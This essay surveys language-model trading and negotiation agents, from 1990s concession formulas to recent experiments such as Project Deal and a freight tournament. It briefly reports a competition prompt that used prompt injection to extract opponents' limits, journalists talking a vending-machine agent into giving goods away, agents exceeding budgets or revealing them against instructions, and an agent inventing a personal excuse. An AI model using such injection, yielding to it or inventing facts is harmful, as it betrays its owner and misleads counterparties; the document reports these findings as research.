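Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, four of them in every run and Qwen3-32B in 40 percent of runs. Some drove the price close to the forecast limit of 1,000. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Reasoning did not always help, since Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with reasoning on but not with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability to project a trend to form a bubble, but that the most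 capable models work out the fundamental value instead.

The two studies used different models, which may explain much of the disagreement. Henning and colleagues' prompt also stated the final payment of 14 and warned against paying more, whereas Saxena and colleagues' agents had to calculate 60 from the dividend and interest rate. Training data may have helped some models. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the price formula even though the prompt didn't include it, and it identified the 2008 experiment the market was based on.

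Mixing models didn't reliably prevent bubbles. Saxena and colleagues put six models together, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and bubbles appeared in 52 percent of 50 runs. In Henning and colleagues' mixed markets, one of three runs produced a bubble.

Models that kept prices stable when trading with copies of themselves could behave differently when trading with other models. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it first forecast 60 but soon began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini followed the trend more cautiously in the same position. Bubbles took longer to form, but it earned 320, less than the Qwen agents' average of 406.

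## Bargaining by formula and bargaining in words

In a double auction, a seller that asks too much loses the sale to another seller. When one buyer and one seller deal only with each other, a sale depends on how much each will concede, and whoever concedes less gets the better price. The negotiating programs of the 1990s used formulas to decide how fast to concede. Language models can also give reasons, plead and make things up, and some have agreed to prices that their instructions ruled out.

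### A formula for conceding

*Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) sets out formulas for agents that buy and sell services. In an example from British Telecom, a customer-service agent had to find another agent to check a customer's credit before quoting a price for the customer's new network. The two agents negotiated over price, quality, timing and the penalty for breaking the contract. Neither knew the other's limits or whether any deal could suit both.

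The simplest kind of formula makes the offer depend on time. If a buyer starts at a price *min*, will pay at most *max* and must finish by time *T*, its offer at time *t* is

offer(*t*) = *min* + (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/β</sup> × (*max* − *min*).

The number β sets how fast an agent concedes. Faratin and colleagues call a buyer with β below 1 "Boulware" and one with β above 1 a "Conceder". A buyer that starts at $50, will pay up to $100 and has until time 10 makes the following offers.

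| Time | β = 0.2 (slow) | β = 1 (steady) | β = 5 (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $55.00 | $81.50 |
| 5 | $51.60 | $75.00 | $93.50 |
| 9 | $79.50 | $95.00 | $99.00 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

Suppose this buyer meets a seller that opens at $110, will go as low as $60 and uses the same formula in reverse. An agent accepts once the other side's offer is at least as good as the one it was about to make, so they agree roughly where the two curves meet. If both concede steadily, they agree on $80 at time 6. Conceding slowly gets a better price from an opponent that concedes quickly, so a slow buyer facing a fast seller pays only about $63. If both are slow, the price is $80 again, but they don't agree until about time 9.

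Deadlines also affect the price. If both agents are slow but the seller has to finish by time 8, the seller gives way first and gets only about $65.

An agent could also imitate its opponent. If the seller had just cut its price from $100 to $95, the buyer would multiply its last offer by 100/95, raising a $60 offer to about $63. Other formulas slowed an agent's concessions when it had many potential partners. A designer could combine these rules, for example by weighting time three times as heavily as imitation, and could shift the weights as the deadline approached.

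Faratin and colleagues described negotiation as a form of persuasion, but their agents could persuade only by making another offer. Each message accepted the deal, rejected it, or gave a value for each issue. Each value was a number or a choice from a fixed list.

### What the negotiation tournament rewarded

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest that began in 2010, let researchers compare such strategies. Teams entered programs that bargained in pairs, usually over several issues at once and before a deadline. Each program knew its own preferences but not its opponent's. Like the 1998 agents, the programs exchanged offers but not arguments.

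Tough programs could do very well. HardHeaded, which won the 2011 competition, conceded little until shortly before the deadline. But when both sides are tough, they may run out of time, and delay can also reduce the value of a deal. Analyses of the entries found that the best rate of concession depends on the opponent. A program can hold out against an opponent that keeps conceding, but it may need to concede something to one that doesn't.

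A program that makes good offers can still do badly if it accepts at the wrong moment. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, prompted partly by the competition's results, compared rules for accepting an offer across a wide range of bidding strategies and proposed new rules that did better than existing ones.

The trade-off between price and the risk of no deal also appears in newer work. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, language models and Bayesian agents play the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents, which use probability theory to update their beliefs during the game, earned the most, although the other side often rejected their aggressive proposals.

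### Deals outside the budget

A buyer that follows the 1998 formula cannot offer more than its maximum, because (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/β</sup> never exceeds 1. A language-model buyer has only an instruction to stay within its budget, which it may not follow.

*The Automated but Risky Game* measured how often this happens. The buyer and the seller both knew the product's retail price, but only the seller knew its wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent below the wholesale cost, where the agents should have made no deal, to 20 percent above the retail price. Nine models played both roles and bargained for up to 30 rounds over each of 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes.

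As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-3.5 and 0.4 to 4.8 percent for the other seven models. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices below cost 7.9 percent of the time overall and almost 18.5 percent when the buyer's budget was lowest. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent got a discount and bought the phone for $900.

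Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked for the buyer's budget early on, and the buyer revealed it despite an instruction not to unless necessary. The seller then based its price on that number, and the buyer accepted. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

A larger budget also led to smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest averages. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a buyer with a budget below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. The study also found that buyers with plenty of money tended to accept the first price they could afford. The 1998 formula has a similar weakness, since raising the steady buyer's maximum from $100 to $120 raises its offer at time 5 from $75 to $85. With either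 kind of agent, a user might pay less by setting a limit below what they can afford.

Weaker models also got worse deals when they bargained with a stronger one. When DeepSeek-R1 sold to one of three weaker models, the buyer paid 1 to 2 percent more than another DeepSeek-R1 would have paid. When the weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they received 7 to 14 percent less. These comparisons use dollar averages of well over $1 million, so they mostly reflect home sales and may not apply to phones.

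### Easy agreements and poor contracts

In Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *From Chats to Markets*, language models negotiated price along with terms such as delivery speed, return policies and the length of a lease. The study introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. In each round, an agent wrote a message and proposed a complete contract in a fixed format.

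A lower price helps the buyer as much as it hurts the seller, but changing other terms can leave both better off. If faster delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4, including it adds $6 to their combined gain, whatever the price. Each agent had only its own valuations of the terms, so the agents had to find these gains through conversation.

For a valid contract reached in round *t*, the overall score is

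0.99<sup>*t*−1</sup> × (20 + 320 × *r*<sub>b</sub> × *r*<sub>s</sub>),

where *r*<sub>b</sub> and *r*<sub>s</sub> are the buyer's and seller's gains as shares of the largest possible combined gain. A perfect contract, split equally in the first round, scores 100. A first-round contract that achieves 60 percent of the possible gain and splits it equally scores 48.8. So does one that achieves the whole gain but gives one side 90 percent of it.

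| Model | Overall score | Ran out of time | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.6% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 3.1% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 7.5% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 5.7% | 3.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 8.2% | 3.2 |

The models almost always finished well before the 20-round limit, but their contracts missed 33 to 43 percent of the possible combined gain on average. Many could have scored higher by talking longer, since each extra round reduced the score by only 1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the largest possible gain most often, in 21.2 percent of its agreements, but it frequently left one side with most of the benefit. No model produced contracts that were both efficient and reasonably fair more than 8.9 percent of the time.

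Average scores fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in markets with more traders. Before each message, the agents wrote a private estimate of the other side's limit and tactics. Removing this step lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 3.5 points in one-on-one bargaining and by 5.7 points in the larger markets. Cosentino and colleagues, however, found that merely knowing an opponent's preferences did not reliably improve an agent's deals.

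### Warmth and dominance

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran an MIT-led competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental and the terms of a job.

The preprint analyses about 120,000 negotiations between agents written by 253 people. A later version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

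Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression on their opponents. In the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one term for another, they also earned more points overall. But in completed deals alone, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they completed, but created less value for the two sides together.

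A failed negotiation earns nothing, so warm agents can earn more overall even though they do worse in each deal. In an invented example, a warm agent that closes 80 percent of its negotiations at 45 points per deal averages 36 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that closes 60 percent at 55 points averages 33. The effect of dominance on reaching a deal is less clear. The preprint reports no significant effect, but Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end without an agreement.

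The results look like the old contrast between fast and slow concession. An agent that concedes quickly also closes more deals on worse terms, and a prompt that asks for empathy may make the model concede more as well as speak more kindly. Warm agents did express more thanks and use more positive language. But participants chose their own prompts, so the study cannot separate the effect of kind words from that of larger concessions.

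Two prompts did especially well by using features of language models. One, Inject+Voss, claimed the most value. It used prompt injection, an attack that sellers can also hide in product listings, to make opponents reveal the terms they would accept. If an opponent then offered worse terms than those, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Because of this tactic, the agent ranked in the bottom 4 percent for the impression it left.

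The overall winner told the agent to work out its goals, its acceptable prices and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. The winner also included safeguards to keep opponents from extracting this information. The agent reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. Faratin and colleagues' programmers had to do much of the same preparation before their agents could start, since the formula needs a range of acceptable prices.

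### Project Deal

Unlike the studies described so far, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real goods. Language models sold employees' belongings to their colleagues. The company gave 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office a budget of $100 each. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave.

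The agents then spent a week posting items, making offers and haggling on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They could not consult their owners, even before completing a deal. In the market that counted, they listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met to exchange the goods, which included a bag of 19 ping-pong balls and a snowboard whose buyer already owned the same model.

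Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel with the same people. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants did not know how the markets differed until they had completed a survey.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent, and they got better prices. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of $20.05. The same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

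Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about model quality than a comparison of people who chose their own agents. The price estimates are less reliable than the difference in the number of deals because they include only items that sold. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates could overstate their bargaining advantage.

The owners' instructions seemed to matter much less. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to what sellers received. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less either.

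However, the result for buyers is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.78), which implies a margin of error of about $4 either way. That range includes a saving as large as the one from having a better model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompting did have effects, but they had far more negotiations, and their participants could test and refine their prompts before the final round.

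People with weaker agents mostly did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus agent's purchases and sales and 11 preferred their Haiku agent's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

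This is understandable, because a person who sees a bicycle sell for $38 has no reason to think that another agent would have sold it for $65. The participants saw the results from all four markets, which an ordinary customer would not. Many of the differences were only a few dollars, and the sets of items varied from market to market, so someone could reasonably prefer the set with worse prices. These volunteers worked for the company that made the agents and may have been unusually well disposed towards them, but 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

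### What words add

The bicycle sale at $65 illustrates what an agent can do with words. The buyer had asked Claude to speak like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. His agent said that a bicycle "would just turn everything around for this poor, tired cowboy" and that he had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75. The buyer's agent pointed out that the tires and latch needed work and offered $55, and the two settled on $65.

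The exchange contains three things that Faratin and colleagues' agents could not express. The first is a reason for a lower price, in this case that the bicycle needs repairs. A seller agent in their 1998 model could receive a lower offer, but not an explanation of why the product was worth less than the seller's estimate.

The second is the buyer's limit. The old agents revealed some information through their concessions, but they couldn't state the most they would pay. Disclosing the $100 did no obvious harm here, since the seller asked for less, but it resembles the mistake that led buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* to pay more than the retail price. In another Project Deal sale, an agent offered $3 for the ping-pong balls and said it could spend up to $5. It explained that its owner had told it to buy itself a gift, and the seller's agent agreed enthusiastically.

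The third is an appeal to sympathy based on a made-up character. The buyer requested this performance, but agents also invent facts without being asked. One agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The lie did no harm there, but a false claim about a product's condition or a rival offer could change a price.

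People can use the same methods on an agent. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal described a vending machine in its newsroom for which Claude chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. Journalists talked it into giving goods away, partly by inventing company rules and documents. An ordinary vending machine does not have this weakness because it cannot take arguments as input.

Training probably contributes to this weakness. Developers train language models to be helpful and follow instructions, which is useful when the request comes from the agent's owner. But in a negotiation, the other side can also ask for help, and helping usually means accepting a worse price. Even an honest appeal can hurt the owner if the agent treats the other side's needs as its own task.

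### The concessions beneath the talk

Despite the cowboy's speeches, the bicycle sold for $65, exactly halfway between the seller's asking price of $75 and the buyer's offer of $55. Programs that conceded steadily and at equal rates would have reached the same price from those two offers. But the same bicycle sold for $38 in another market, so the two owners' limits alone did not determine the price. The opening offers, the concessions, the words or some combination must have differed.

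Other experiments show signs of both fast and slow concession. The AgenticPay models settled after three to seven rounds on average, although they were allowed 20, and PrefBench's sellers also reached most agreements almost immediately. But in Smith's auction, GPT-5.4 moved its offers one cent at a time and often ran out of turns. The language models' concession speed seems to depend much more on the setting and the prompt than a formula's does, because a formula keeps the same β in every market until a programmer or a strategy changes it.

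Deadlines may explain part of the difference. Faratin and colleagues' agents conceded because time was running out. *The Automated but Risky Game* gave its buyers a core prompt that set a budget but no deadline, and some weaker models kept asking for a lower price long after the seller had stated a final one. A formula-based buyer with a deadline would have reached its maximum offer by then and stopped.

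Final prices alone cannot show whether words or concessions decide a negotiation. A better test would use a formula to set every price and a language model to write the messages, then vary only the tone. If warm messages led to more deals at the same prices, the difference would come from the words. A second version could keep the messages neutral and vary β, which changes the concession curve. If this reproduced the results for warm and dominant agents, the classical concession curves would explain those results more than language does.

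### Will better models be harder to persuade?

Some evidence suggests that irrelevant talk has less effect as models improve. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, GPT-3.5 sometimes overpaid after revealing a large budget, while newer models such as GPT-4.1 and o3 did not. o1 was harder to anchor than GPT-4o, and in Magentic Marketplace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted sales tactics that worked on weaker models.

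Liu and colleagues ran another small test, in which a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but included an extreme condition in its message, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused.

A more capable model could work out what a deal is worth to its owner and then ignore anything the other side says that doesn't change that value. The winning agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition prepared in a similar way. Ordinary software could also block any payment above the owner's budget, though the model could still be talked into a poor deal within that budget.

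The improvement is uneven, though. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget 0.4 percent of the time, while o3, a much stronger negotiator, exceeded its budget 2.7 percent of the time. The tests also used fixed attacks or opponents that were not trained to persuade. The journalists could try one argument after another until something worked, and a seller's agent could do the same with thousands of customers.

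Better models may also become better at persuading. Opus and Haiku belonged to the same generation, yet Opus got better prices. If both sides improve equally, the gains may cancel out, but a customer with an older or cheaper model could still get a worse deal from a shop with the latest one.

A good agent also shouldn't ignore everything it hears. If the bicycle's latch really is broken, the seller should accept less, because other buyers will notice the fault too. The agent therefore has to judge whether a claim is true and relevant, and even a model that reasons better can be wrong about a latch it can't inspect.

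## General-purpose models in place of purpose-built traders

In 2000, Kephart and colleagues expected software traders to be faster than people and perhaps more expert at narrow tasks, but "less generally capable and flexible than we are". They imagined an economy of specialized programs, in which one that looked for reviews of classical recordings might buy a hundred search results from another, agreeing on the price in a fraction of a second. Other programs would earn fees as brokers. Programmers would have to build each of these programs separately.

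A language model can take on any of these jobs once someone describes the job in words. Researchers have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shopper's assistant, an auction trader and a retailer that writes its own slogans. A supply-chain agent such as Deep Maize would have needed mostly new code to trade electricity. But Deep Maize's code also fixed its goal, whereas a general-purpose model has to get its goal from the prompt.

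### A goal in words

Kephart's *Software agents and the route to the information economy* (2002) described trading agents as "endowed with algorithms for maximizing profit or utility". The IBM best-responder is a simple example. Anyone who applies its formula to the same market data gets the same answer, so when prices cycle, a researcher can trace each price cut to the formula and the buyers' habits.

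An instruction to maximise profit is much less exact, because it doesn't specify a time period, an acceptable level of risk or whether a temporary loss is worthwhile. The model fills these gaps with habits from its training and whatever else is in the prompt. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), simulated investors see their cash, their shares, a recent price and a news item, then decide whether to trade. Their prompt also says that most rounds carry no real information and that holding is a reasonable choice, and it instructs them, "Do not trade out of boredom". If these investors rarely trade, the cause may be the advice rather than the market. Without the advice, though, a model might trade too often simply because it had been asked for a decision.

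Language-model agents also favor items from particular sources, which affects what they buy. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines this habit by taking two items from different sources that meet every part of a request equally well, then swapping their source labels. If the model's choice follows the label, the model is responding to the source. A shopping agent with this habit could favor one shop even if its owner had never mentioned shops.

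An experiment's result may therefore come from the deployment instead of the market. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, charged high prices in one deployment and prices near cost in another, with the same product and the same buyers. Researchers can separate the two influences by changing one while holding the other fixed. In Karten and colleagues' price war, the market decided the outcome when buyers compared all five sellers, since most firms failed whichever model ran them, but the model mattered when buyers compared only three.

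The behavior of early trading programs also depended on their settings, as the Q-learning experiments showed, but a researcher could list those settings and rerun the market with other values. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's tendencies, and a new release may change them.

### What the owner wants

In the Trading Agent Competition's travel game, agents received their clients' preferences as numbers, such as preferred dates and the dollar value of a better hotel, so they could calculate exactly what a trip was worth to each client. A language-model agent often has to work out what its owner wants from a conversation, so it can trade skilfully and still get something its owner doesn't want.

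Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured these two problems separately. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and hoped to leave with one they would enjoy over the summer. Each spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. A Claude agent then pitched, haggled and made deals on their behalf with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The employees also ranked ten books according to their interests, which let Anthropic check how well each agent represented its owner.

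The agents' rankings of ten books matched their owners' on 61 percent of pairs, an average of about 27 out of 45, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the average agent still put about 18 pairs in the wrong order.

The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. As a simplified example, suppose two people would each prefer the other's book, and each agent has an independent 61 percent chance of getting its owner's preference right. Both agents will agree to the swap only 37 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.61). If both people would rather keep what they have, the agents will swap the books anyway 15 percent of the time (0.39 × 0.39). Better bargaining would not prevent either mistake. These figures don't estimate the actual losses, because the real agents had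 many possible partners and could probably tell a favorite from a book their owner would hate more easily than they could separate two similar novels.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, which fits the results of Anthropic's earlier Project Deal. Instructions to bargain harder give an agent no information about which novel its owner would like.

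Books are a demanding test because readers often can't explain their own taste. Missing information should be less of a problem for a company buying memory modules, which can specify the type, quantity and maximum price.

An owner may also accept some mistakes in return for less work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe using agents as a trade-off between decision quality and effort saved. Someone who would enjoy most of the ten books might be happy with the third-best after a five-minute chat. To make that choice sensibly, though, they need to know how good the agent's decisions are.

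*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to build an agent may lead people to trust it too much. Interview participants helped develop an agent to represent their energy preferences, and they could edit its description of them. A person who recognises themselves in such a description may assume that the agent will choose as they would. To test that assumption more reliably, the researcher planned to give the agent and the person the same survey questions and compare their answers. The agents were also due to trade surplus solar power in a simulated neighbourhood, where a misunderstood preference would affect who bought and sold.

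### Specialists against language models

In freight, an agent's owner can state every preference in dollars, so a purpose-built program loses nothing by being unable to hold a conversation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated freight market to compare nine specialist programs with one another and then with nine language models.

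Shippers want to move goods at a low price, and carriers want a high one. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at once, and each side gets up to six turns per negotiation. Each turn is an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, without supporting arguments. Software then pairs shippers with carriers from the agreed deals, giving shippers the cheapest carriers it can and carriers the best-paying shippers. A carrier can therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival, and anyone left without a partner earns nothing.

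A carrier's margin is its price minus the route's reference price. On a route with a reference price of $2,000, the carrier may charge between $1,850 and $2,150, so it can lose up to $150 on a job.

The specialists used fixed rules, search, calculation, imitation or reinforcement learning. One of the strongest, OPT2, scores each price it could offer with a formula of the form

expected value = *P* × *v* + (1 − *P*) × *c*.

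*P* is the estimated chance that the other side accepts, *v* is what the price is worth on a scale from 0 (the worst allowed) to 1 (the target), and *c* is the value of continuing if the offer fails. With *c* at 0.3, a price worth 0.8 with a 50 percent chance of acceptance scores 0.55. A price worth 0.6 with a 90 percent chance scores 0.57, so OPT2 would choose the second price. OPT2 estimates *P* by fitting a straight line to the other side's past offers and extending it one step. Another program, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers and uses a separate model to decide when to accept.

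No specialist program came first as both carrier and shipper. With nine programs on each side, ML2 earned the most as a carrier, with an average margin of $98.50, or 6.6 percent of the reference price. Three others, including OPT2 at $83.50, were statistically tied with it. The simplest rule-based program, R, found work 93 percent of the time but lost an average of $45.80. As shippers, eight of the nine programs finished within $86 of one another, with OPT2 seventh and ML2 eighth.

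The language models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model competed with R, OPT2 and ML2 on the same side of the market for 40 simulated days in each role.

| Trader | As carrier: share of days matched, average margin | As shipper: share of days matched, average profit |
|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 100%, $69 | 99%, $1,118 |
| OPT2 | 100%, $64 | 100%, $1,149 |
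| R | 100%, −$61 | 100%, $1,163 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, $25 | 97%, $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100%, −$21 | 100%, $909 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, −$113 | 100%, $549 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%, −$136 | 60%, $407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3%, −$0.40 | 3%, $4 |

The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2 by a statistically significant margin and won none. They lost 10 of 18 comparisons with R and won four. Two of those wins were by models that often failed to complete a deal and so scored zero on days when R lost money. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any shipper, including the specialists, but its lead was too small to rule out chance.

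The study measures the language models' response times but not their monetary cost. Llama 3.3 70B took about 30 seconds per response. It bargained with four partners and had up to six turns with each, so a day's negotiations could take 12 minutes if the responses came one after another. OPT2 needs at most a few hundred short calculations per offer. DeepSeek-R1 70B averaged about 92 seconds per response against a 90-second limit, which is why it almost never completed a deal. Everything ran on one workstation whose graphics card couldn't hold the largest models, so better hardware would shorten these times and might improve DeepSeek's results.

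The contest favored the specialists in other ways. The researchers gave the language models a single prompt and did not try to improve it. According to the paper, the prompt contained the model's price limits and the history of one negotiation, while the specialists could also see how their other negotiations were going. The newest of the three model families dates from January 2025, and no leading commercial models were included. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software, a potential conflict of interest that they disclose.

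### Twenty models in one market

*Market-Bench* tests twenty language models, including leading commercial ones, but no purpose-built traders. Each model runs a shop with 22,500 units of money and bids for stock in auctions of eight products. The highest bidders win and pay what they bid, so a low bid may leave a shop with nothing to sell, while a high one leaves little room for profit. Each shop then sets its prices and writes a slogan. Software compares the slogan with a hidden description of each buyer, which may mention traits such as thrift or a concern for quality. A closer match makes the buyer more likely to notice the shop. The buyer then chooses the cheapest shop it has noticed that has the product.

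Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 over ten runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104. Together they earned just over half of the total profit of all 20 models. Phi-4, with only 14 billion parameters, made 7,565, about the same as GPT-4o. Many of the others roughly broke even, and Qwen3-30B-A3B never submitted a valid bid.

The models' average scores for matching slogans to buyers ranged only from 0.64 to 0.69, so slogans don't explain these gaps. The less successful models mostly ran short of stock, which suggests that they bid badly. Early winners also had more money for the next auction, so differences in profit probably exaggerate differences in skill. All 20 models could write an acceptable slogan, but they differed widely in how well they did the numerical work that the early trading programs were built for.

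### Does a narrow task still favor a narrow program?

The freight results suggest that purpose-built traders still outperform language models, at least older ones. In the bargaining study by Qian and colleagues, agents that used probability theory also earned more than language models. It is still unclear whether purpose-built traders would outperform today's best models. A model like Gemini 2.5 Pro might do much better in the freight market than the ones tested, but *Market-Bench* can't settle the question because it has no OPT2 for comparison.

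General-purpose models can also fail at steps that a purpose-built trader would never get wrong. In one freight negotiation, DeepSeek-R1 7B forfeited after trying three times to accept an offer while also naming a price, which the rules did not allow. Ordinary software around the model could correct this kind of error, so the forfeit is weak evidence of how well the model bargains.

Purpose-built traders depend on the market staying close to the one they were designed for. One reinforcement-learning program in the freight tournament had practised one negotiation at a time and had never lost an agreed deal to a rival during practice. When the researchers left only seven shippers for nine carriers, it found work on 16 percent of days, down from 62 percent. A second version practised against rivals and found work over 90 percent of the time as a carrier, but it earned little. De Avila-Armenta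 and colleagues attribute the low earnings to a mistake in its training, during which it had no information about how its other negotiations were going.

Sophistication does not always help, even in purpose-built agents. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite an analysis of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition in which MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, beat the strongest entries from four years of the contest by exploiting regularities in the games. In the freight market, though, the simplest programs did worst as carriers.

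A language model could also build the specialist instead of doing the bargaining. The freight paper cites research on classic games in which a language model that chose its own moves usually lost to an agent that combined search with an explicit model of the game written by a language model. A trading system could divide the work similarly. The language model would interview the owner and read the product descriptions, and a program like OPT2 would set the offers. This combination, which the freight tournament didn't test, would address both weaknesses, since the program would calculate well and the language model could replace the program when the market changed.

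### Many traders, one model

Teams in the Trading Agent Competition wrote their own agents, so one team's mistake did not automatically become everyone's. Two owners who use the same language model may share its mistakes without knowing it. Statistics gives a simple account of why this matters. Suppose *N* traders each estimate what a share is worth, their errors have a typical size σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The typical error of the average estimate is

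σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

If each trader's estimate is typically off by $10 (σ) and the errors are independent, the average of six estimates is typically off by about $4.10, and the average of a hundred by only $1. If the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.8, the average of six is off by about $9.10 and the average of a hundred by about $9. Adding more copies of a model helps little in this case because it averages out only the random variation between them, not the tendency they share.

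*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* tells its investors in their prompt that they are independent and don't know any other trader, but notes that this instruction doesn't make them statistically independent. If two copies of a model both misjudge the same news item, they may sell at the same time without communicating.

Traders that run on different model families aren't necessarily independent either. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) gave managers from four model families $100,000 each in simulated money and had them trade at live market prices for seven trading days in October 2026. Managers from all four families delegated research to agents that ran on a shared set of models, so managers from different families could act on the same faulty research.

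There is still little direct evidence on markets that mix different models. In Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets, bubbles were rarer than in single-model markets of the most bubble-prone models but more common than in those of the stable models. *Market-Bench* also mixes models, but it has no matching single-model markets to isolate the effect of mixing.

Variety among buyers may matter as much as variety among sellers. If every buyer used a model that took the first offer, no careful shoppers would be left to protect the careless ones.

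The five sellers in Kephart and colleagues' simulated price wars also all followed the same rule, and the wars changed when one seller used a different rule. A market of identical language models resembles those simulations more than it resembles the tournament, so some old results could be more likely to return.

### Incentives that act on any trader

Kephart and colleagues warned that it would be dangerous to apply theories based on human traders directly to software, and a similar warning could apply to using the old software results for language models. But many of those results came from incentives and market rules, which don't depend on how a trader reasons. Auction rules produced nearly all the possible gains from trade even with zero-intelligence traders, which named prices at random.

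The freight tournament is a newer example. With seven carriers for nine shippers, at least two shippers must go without a carrier, however well they bargain. Average profits fell by $171 to $346 for eight of the nine shipper programs. These drops were much larger than the $86 gap between the best and worst of those eight in the balanced market. Under the shortage, none of the 36 comparisons between shipper programs was statistically significant.

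Skill can still matter when partners are scarce. When nine carriers competed for seven shippers, 30 of the 36 comparisons between carrier programs were significant. The researchers drew new routes and prices for each condition, which could account for part of the fall in shippers' profits. The tests with shortages included no language models.

Language models also don't always respond to an incentive. Bichler and colleagues' raw-history agents mostly left prices high, although a small cut would have immediately increased their profits. Price theory did not predict their behavior, even though it correctly identified the profitable move.

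Old results are therefore a safer guide for rules that work without the agent's cooperation, such as a reverse auction or a spending limit enforced by ordinary software. A rule that relies on agents to respond to profit opportunities or penalties needs testing on the models people will use, and again when those models change.
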